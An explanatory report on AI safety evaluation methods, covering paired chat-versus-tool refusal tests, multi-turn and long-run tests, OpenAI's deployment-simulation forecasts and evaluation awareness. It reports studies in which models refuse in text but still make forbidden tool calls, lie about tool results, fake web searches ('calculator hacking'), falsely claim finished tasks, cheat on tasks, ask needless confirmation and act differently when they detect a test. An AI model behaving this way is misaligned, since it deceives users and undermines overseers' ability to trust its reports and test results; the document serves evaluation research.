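The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Increasing the assumed delay from zero to a year reduced the overall median gap from 14.84 to 3.83 points but did not eliminate it.

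Unreported settings are a bigger problem for the coverage matrix than old models. Among papers with full text available, only 21.2% of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those that tested a model capable of using tools stated whether it had any. Without these settings, an evaluator often can't tell which row of the matrix a result belongs in. Abstracts are little help, since about half draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model studied.

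*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found a similar trend with a simpler measure, the average time between a model's release and the publication of a medical study of it. That time rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Randomized controlled trials, which usually give the strongest evidence about a treatment or tool, used models more than a year older than those in the reference group of studies. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a rigorous trial of an old model and a weaker study of the one it uses.

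A study that tested an old model can still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. They also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. The best available model is not always the right comparison, because many people use cheaper or older ones. Gringras and Salahshoor had also planned to compare the tested models with the best affordable ones, but lacked the historical prices.

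An evaluator should therefore compare a study's model and settings with those in the profile of use. A 2026 paper on GPT-4o without tools may be good evidence for a clinic that still runs GPT-4o in a chat window. The cell stays empty for a clinic whose agent searches patient records overnight, because the paper did not test tool use.

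## Measuring whether old scores carry over to a new use

When no published study fits an empty cell in the coverage matrix, an evaluator can use a paired test to check whether an existing score carries over, instead of assuming that it does. The test gives the same model the same requests in both deployment modes. For example, it can show whether a model that refuses harmful requests in chat also refuses to act on them when it has tools.

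### The paired test

Only the mode should change. The model version, the requests, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the definition of harm stay the same as far as possible. The evaluator records the result of every request in each mode, because totals don't show which results changed.

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 200 harmful requests in a chat window, and the model refuses 180 of them. The evaluator then gives the model tools and repeats the requests. The model makes a forbidden tool call on 27 of the 180 requests it refused in chat, and on 15 of the 20 it did not refuse.

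| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 153 | 27 | 180 |
| Did not refuse in chat | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The text score is 180/200 = 90%, and the action score is 158/200 = 79%.

The evaluator should report the difference between the scores with its interval. Only requests whose result changed affect the difference. Here 27 became worse and 5 became better, so the difference is (27 − 5)/200, or 11 percentage points. If *b* results became worse and *c* became better among *n* requests, the standard error is:

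√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

This gives 2.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 6 to 16 points. If the evaluator had used different requests in each mode, the interval would have been about 4 to 18 points, and the evaluator would have needed roughly 350 requests per mode to make it as narrow as the paired interval.

Evaluators also need the share of old passes that fail in the new mode, because the difference between the two scores can hide these failures. In the example, the share is 27/180, or 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 21%. If the model had instead made forbidden calls on 20 of the requests it refused in chat and on none of the others, both scores would have been 90%, even though one in nine refusals did not carry over.

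Anyone choosing between models also needs to know whether the models' ranking changes when they have tools. Suppose a second model refuses 170 of the 200 requests in chat. With tools, it makes forbidden calls on 9 of those 170 requests and on 11 of the other 30. Its text score is 85% and its action score is 90%, so it ranks below the first model in chat and above it with tools.

Percentages from such tests are easy to confuse. In the example, 15% of refusals were followed by a forbidden call, but 64% of forbidden calls (27 of 42) followed a refusal. Published studies use both kinds of percentage.

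Models also vary in how they respond to the same request, so the evaluator should run the chat test twice. If 5 of the 180 refusals disappear in the second chat run, some of the 27 failures with tools are probably ordinary variation too. This check requires results for individual requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without an agent harness on 50 requests, each run three times. The researchers had refusal counts for each run but could not tell which requests a model had refused more than once.

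### Refusals in text and forbidden tool calls

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came close to this design. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested five models whose weights anyone can download. Each model received 384 harmful requests in a chat version and in versions with tools. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required authorization.

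The table gives the results under ordinary prompting. The middle column is the share of all harmful requests that led to no unsafe call.

| Model | Refused in chat | No unsafe call with tools | Chat refusals followed by an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 71% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 46% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 83% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 65% | 29% |

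The 95% intervals for the last column extend at most nine points either way, so every model had some refusals that did not carry over. Qwen3 also fell from second place to last in the ranking, and five of the ten pairs of models changed order.

But three of the five models did better with tools than expected from their refusal rates. Low tool use explains some of this. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A model that rarely uses tools will rarely misuse them, but it is also less useful as an agent.

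Llama's place in the ranking is uncertain because its unsafe rate on harmful tool requests was 29% in the main results but 61% in a follow-up experiment in the same paper. The other four models' rates differed by no more than about four points between the two experiments.

The design also changed the wording of the requests along with the mode. The chat requests did not mention tools, while the versions with tools named specific ones, so Gupta and colleagues could not attribute the failures to the tools alone. An evaluator could separate the two effects by adding runs in which tools are available but the requests keep their chat wording.

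The system prompt made a large difference for some models. Adding explicit safety reminders cut the share of chat refusals that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. A paired test with one system prompt may therefore predict little about a product that uses another.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (February 2026) had already analysed 17,420 runs of six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they scored the model's final message and its tool calls in the same run, without a separate chat version. Their results show whether an operator can trust a refusal in an agent's final message, but not whether a chat score carries over.

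With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in text, or 79.3%. Claude's rate under the same prompt was 7.2%. With a prompt that stressed safety, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the scenarios used known techniques for getting around safeguards, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

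A refusal can be consistent with an earlier forbidden call. The tool calls came before the final message, so a model may have retrieved private records, detected the problem and then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira still counted the retrieval as a violation, which is reasonable if the agent had no right to see the records. An evaluator who cares mainly about what reaches the user would also need their measure of leaks, which counts forbidden calls followed by private data in the answer.

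The results also depend on how often each model used tools. Under a neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of all runs, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, however, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven smaller open models on 296 harmful requests, with a single tool that fetches a web page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful calls. This is a share of calls, so it corresponds to the 64% in the invented example, not the 15%.

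Reading a web page does no damage by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also judged whether the answers were harmful. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so it would have ranked as the safest on a test that counted only tool calls. But it often answered harmfully without fetching anything, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful overall, the third-highest rate.

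The same study has the best evidence that refusal can carry over. The researchers trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The training contained no tool calls, but three models made fewer harmful calls afterwards:

| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call before training | Reduction after training (points) |
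|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 |
| Hermes-3 | 84.5% | 54.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 61.5 |

These models still called the tool on about 95% to 99% of harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped using it. The other four results are harder to interpret. Two models stopped calling the tool on harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one kept most but not all of its harmless calls. Each model had only one training run, so this is early evidence, but it suggests that text refusals and tool calls are partly connected, more strongly in some models than in others.

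### Single messages and whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations because a model may handle the first message well and a later one badly. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has one model simulate the user and reply to the model being tested. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Anthropic also warns against using refusal as the only measure, since someone in a crisis may need support and a referral to human help.

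In an earlier set of tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported these shares of appropriate responses:

| Model | Single message | Simulated conversation | Continuation of an older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models scored within 1.5 points of each other on the single-message test, but were 30 points apart in the simulated conversations and 55 points apart in the continued ones. The single-message score therefore barely showed the older model's weakness. However, the tests used different material, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of conversation length alone.

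A change in scoring can also produce a drop. Suppose a model gives an appropriate reply 98.6% of the time, however long the conversation has lasted, and the evaluator fails any conversation with one bad reply. If the replies were independent, the model would pass 0.986¹⁰, or about 87%, of ten-reply conversations, which is close to Opus 4.5's 86%. The same calculation gives about 75% for Opus 4.1, well above its actual 56%. The number of replies is hypothetical, but an evaluator should do this calculation before concluding that a model gets worse as a conversation continues. Reporting the failure rate at each reply would show whether it does.

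Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared how often attacks on 15 models succeeded in one message and over several. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models, with the multi-message rate higher for some and lower for others. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded 34% of the time in one message but only 8% over several, the lowest multi-message rate in the group. Applying a standard deduction to single-message safety scores would therefore be wrong, because some models' scores should go up.

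### Answers that people have to use

In many uses of AI, the result depends on what a person does with the model's answer. A randomized study led by Andrew Bean, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), measured this for medical advice. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they would normally choose.

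| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either task. At identifying conditions, the models alone scored about 60 points higher than people using them. People often left out important details when describing the case and did not always adopt a correct suggestion. Neither problem can occur when an evaluator pastes the full case description into a model.

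The researchers also replaced the people with simulated patients, and the results did not predict how the real people had done. That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's simulated conversations as well. But the participants were acting out written cases, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models in the study are also old now.

For code, the person who matters is often the maintainer who decides whether a change enters a project. SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes automated tests. METR, a research organization that measures AI systems' abilities, asked four maintainers of three projects from the benchmark to review 296 patches written by AI. Its 2026 report, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included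 poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program.

METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches must reflect differences between reviewers or stricter standards in the study. METR therefore divided the AI results by 68%. For example, a raw approval rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%. Even after this correction, approval was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score on average.

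The agents had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, who normally would, could not respond to the maintainers' comments. The result is strongest for agents that submit finished work without discussion. A programmer who reviews each draft and asks for changes might get much more acceptable code from the same model.

### Longer runs

A paired test can also change only the length of a task. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on artificial tasks with a known number of dependent steps. In one of them, an agent followed a hidden chain of links and had to inspect each link to find the next. These are the results for four of the larger or better-known models:

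| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models scored 100% at two steps, so a two-step test could not have separated them or revealed the later decline.

Extrapolating from shorter runs can overestimate success on longer ones. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at 8. For Qwen2.5-72B, that would be 0.87², or about 76%, but the actual rate was 13%. For DeepSeek-V3, it would be 45%, but the actual rate was 27%. These estimates were too high because the chance of success per step did not stay constant. In Mittal's longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to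 44% in the last third.

The individual figures are rough. They are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell, and with so few runs a result of 13% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 38%. One small model improved from 7% at four steps to 33% at 16. The fall from 87% to 13% is too large to be noise, but a difference between 13% and 27% could easily be noise.

Mittal's projections to published benchmarks are less reliable than the measurements. The paper gives an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, so the projection does not follow from the formula. An evaluator should use the measured results instead.

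Mittal also varied how much of the history the model could see while keeping the underlying tasks the same. Success fell faster with length when the harness shortened the history. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores rose after it turned on summaries of old messages, but OpenAI also preserved the model's earlier reasoning, whereas Mittal's shortened history removed much of the agent's own work. A company that changes how its product condenses long histories should therefore repeat its long-run tests.

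The models in this study include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far weaker than current agents, so the number of steps at which they failed is weak evidence of where a newer model would fail. To find that point, an evaluator would have to run the same kind of task at increasing lengths until the success rate clearly drops.

### Small models, artificial tools and different graders

Many of these experiments used small open models, which researchers can run cheaply and inspect internally but which may have had less safety training than commercial ones. However, Cartagena and Teixeira found refusals alongside forbidden calls in all six of their larger models. Size also didn't explain the results of Gupta and colleagues, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost a larger share of its refusals than the 7-billion-parameter Command R. It is fairly safe to conclude that a text score can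 be misleading about actions, but nobody knows how large the error is for a new model until someone tests it. Testing need not be expensive, as Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on model access for their whole experiment.

Artificial tools are a more serious problem. Those in *Mind the GAP* returned all their data to any caller, without a login or a permission check. The results therefore measure what models attempt. In the invented example, a permission system that blocked 95% of forbidden calls would leave about two harmful actions instead of 42. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a system of this kind. It reduced leaks of private data by 6 to 31 points under a neutral prompt, but they found no clear change in how often models attempted forbidden calls. (The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more.)

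Artificial tools can also make a model look too safe. Gupta and colleagues recorded the tool calls that models wrote but did not carry them out, so the models never had to deal with a misleading document or a long sequence of results. An artificial test may rank models correctly even if its failure rates are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one evaluation also tended to behave better in production.

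The hardest objection to answer is that the two modes often have different graders. A text grader usually checks for a refusal, while an action grader checks for a forbidden call. But a response that is not a refusal may still be harmless, for example because it is incomplete or wrong. This may be another reason three models in *Behavior Beyond Text* seemed safer with tools than in chat.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that face manipulative users, first checks whether the agent avoided forbidden actions and left the database in a safe state, then separately checks whether it explicitly refused. In a sample of 100 runs with safe outcomes, the automated judge found an explicit refusal in only 58. The other 42 could include runs in which the agent was confused, failed to complete the action or transferred the user to a person. Two human annotators agreed with the judge in 95% of cases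 on average, so most of the gap comes from how success is defined, not from grading mistakes.

Action graders make mistakes too. The rules in *Mind the GAP* wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless runs overall but 14.2% of DeepSeek's. If a grader wrongly flagged 4% of the 180 requests that the model refused in the invented example, about seven of the 27 apparent failures would be grading errors. The evaluator can estimate the rate of false flags by running harmless requests in both modes. It also helps to have people apply one definition of harm to a sample of results from each mode, including some requests that passed in both.

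## Forecasting behaviour from real traffic and checking the forecast

A paired test shows how a model handles requests that an evaluator chose, but not how often people make such requests, so it can't give the failure rate that users will see. Before releasing a model, an AI company can estimate that rate by replaying conversations that users had with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation and describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

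### The five steps

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message. This opening part is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind, and record how often it occurs in the simulated replies. These rates are the forecast, and from this point they are frozen.
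5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If 30 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. If the real rate turns out to be 45 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. An ordinary benchmark score can't be wrong in this way, because it isn't a prediction that later use could contradict.

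The method replaces only one reply, so it doesn't simulate how a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied 20 categories of misbehaviour in the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven categories concern content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. They left out Enterprise customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat.

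The forecasts were compared with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The other uses each rate from the previous model as the forecast for the new one.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers nine content categories across three model changes. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

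| Actual change in the rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Any size | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts make the gap in the top row look more impressive than it is. They concern extremist content, which none of those prompts elicited from any of the models, so the method predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without these three cases, the result is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

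Before a release, nobody knows which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more, so a developer can only act on the changes that the simulation predicts. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least that size and got the direction right for 10 of them, which is still a useful record.

Assuming that nothing would change was a harder method to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it had no overall advantage. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The following table, with rates per 100,000 replies, shows some of its best and worst forecasts:

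| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. Calculator hacking is when the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Chance can't explain the error, since the sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would contain roughly 250 cases. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current version of the method.

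OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold across the releases. For GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates would not change also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold, and that assumption was never wrong by more than a factor of six. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome because common faults tend to stay common. Among the GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

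OpenAI's summary also calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, and the paper's appendix gives the details. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above come from the second set. The first set, the only one that could have informed a decision to release the model, did not clearly beat either simpler method. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected two errors that had favoured their own method, so the remaining advantage over Challenging Prompts no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

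The automated audit has found one new kind of fault, calculator hacking. The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release. Finding one fairly common fault is weak evidence that the audit would catch others. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, because a sample would contain too few examples.

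### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed after the release or because the simulation differed from the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If this self-replay were perfect, it would reproduce the actual rate. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

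forecast / actual = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / actual)

The forecast and the self-replay use the same model and simulated environment, so the ratio between them reflects the change in conversations. The ratio of the self-replay rate to the actual rate reflects the simulated environment. These ratios are closely related to the mix and realism parts of the test-use gap, respectively.

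The two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a fault actually occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies, the self-replay gives 10 and the forecast gives 20. The environment cut the rate to a quarter of its true value, but the other error doubled it, so the forecast is half the true rate.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, and the environment must explain the remaining factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

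Using newer conversations might reduce the other error. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. But OpenAI also changed system prompts in those months, so the variation did not come only from what users asked.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and services they depend on may have changed since the original conversation. If a company let an unreleased model use the live systems instead, the model could do real damage during the test.

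Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. The original run lets the simulator reproduce a temporary failure, for example, but it helps less if the new model takes very different steps.

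The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulator was also GPT-5.4, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so a different judge might still notice a difference.

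Self-replay is better evidence. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding runs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. The paper also forecasts how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but it doesn't report how the forecast compared with behaviour after release, so the published evidence still lacks the fifth step for agents.

OpenAI still uses the method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a result from the system card (OpenAI's published safety document) for GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 1 in 400 simulated tasks based on employees' coding work, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A company can use this rate to plan, since a team that gives the agent 2,000 similar tasks a month should expect about five incidents. It couldn't calculate this from a score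 on deliberately difficult tasks.

### Whether models recognize the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that they are tests than invented ones. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or supervised.

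| Material | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

For each traditional test, the model classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. It also misclassified 5% of real conversations, mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

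These results show that real prefixes remove many clues. In this experiment, nobody asked the model to compare a simulated conversation with a real one, so it may still be able to tell them apart. A model may also notice a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a classifier could use internal activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. Given a random prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These internal differences may not affect behaviour, though.

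A later OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), measured the effect on behaviour more directly by comparing how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymized Codex records.

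All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what many people worry about, which is that models behave well only while they are being watched. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to matter more than their recognizing that it was a test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A plausible explanation is that a model looking for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

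Hsu and Arnesen tested this by changing what they told the models. Saying that the task was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised success substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that the models' guesses about the purpose affect test scores. It doesn't prove that these guesses explain the whole difference from real use, because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones and the real warnings may have been easier to follow.

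OpenAI says the test still helped to compare the models, but the gap varied by about 27 points from model to model. Two models whose test scores differ by less than that could rank in the opposite order in real use.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that deployment simulation has the same problem, because a mistake in a simulated tool response can reveal that the environment is artificial. A reply on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger suspicion in real conversations too. The low rates in the table may not hold for newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A developer would therefore have to repeat the awareness check for each release instead of relying on the result for GPT-5.2.

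### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence on deployment simulation comes from OpenAI, which benefits if people trust its safety checks. OpenAI did publish unfavourable results, including the 21-fold error and the failure to beat the previous rates. No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts. A full replication would need a company's private conversations, its unreleased model and the conversations that followed the release.

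Outsiders can apply the method to WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 of its conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although this difference could be due to chance.

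Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger forecast errors for the six categories of fault most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. These errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The exact figure probably depends on a few extreme cases, since the same study gives a much lower average for a group of faults that includes all six. But larger errors make sense here because people wrote the WildChat conversations in 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled ones contain at most two user messages.

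Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. However, an OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Agreement on the ranking also doesn't show that the forecast rates were accurate. OpenAI could check its own models' rates against real traffic, but it had no such data for its competitors' models.

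Some outside researchers have developed related methods for agents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* takes real, publicly available coding sessions and has an AI auditor continue them for several turns. This gives realistic openings without private data, but the auditor steers the session, so the results can't show how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* had an auditing model criticize and revise its own messages before sending them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model tested, the audits won 26% of realism comparisons, up from 10%. Neither paper checks a forecast against what a model later did.

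### New uses are missing from old conversations

Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method is robust to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do in its environment. This limits how much the method can help with outdated benchmarks. The releases they studied changed the model, but people kept using much the same chat product. The conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecast were also at most about three and a half months older than those used to check it, so it is unsurprising that changes in the conversations caused only small errors.

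Suppose a company gives its assistant the ability to make payments and work overnight. It can replay a million old conversations with the new model and offer it a payment tool in each one, but the people in those conversations were using an assistant that couldn't pay for anything. Few of them would have asked it to settle invoices, and none would have left it to do so overnight. In the test-use gap formula, the new mode therefore has a share *t* of zero and no tested failure rate *g*, and replaying more old conversations wouldn't change either.

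We also can't forecast a new mode's rate by assuming that nothing will change, because it has no previous rate. The comparison after release would eventually include overnight payments, but only after the assistant had started spending customers' money.

Deployment simulation is therefore better at updating a test for an existing mode than at extending it to a new one. A company can replace last year's chat prompts with last month's and get a more representative test of chat. For a new mode, it first needs some real sessions, perhaps from a pilot among its own staff. OpenAI, for example, used its employees' coding runs. Staff sessions may still differ from customers', and OpenAI warns that its internal use reflects how its researchers work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

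## Deciding whether to repair, extend or retire a benchmark

When there is a gap between a benchmark and actual use, it is worth finding out what is wrong with the benchmark before deciding whether to correct, extend, refresh or retire it. Newer prompts from real traffic may help, but they won't correct a wrong answer key or make an easy test harder.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* defines saturation more strictly. The leading models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. A benchmark with indistinguishable but low scores counts as stagnated, because a new kind of model could still outscore the others.

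The researchers measure this with the scores of the best and fifth-best models, *s*₁ and *s*₅, and the standard error (SE) of the difference between them:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers count a benchmark as highly saturated at 0.7 or more, where the gap between first and fifth place is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

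Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 reached that level. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors when several properties were analysed together.

Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Hiding the test data made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test data. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for such benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Hiding test data can still be worthwhile because it makes contamination less likely.

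The figure of 29 is uncertain. The index is based only on the spread of scores, so some of these benchmarks may be stagnated rather than saturated. The researchers also treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Other choices gave a similar ranking, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five.

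### How much room a benchmark has left

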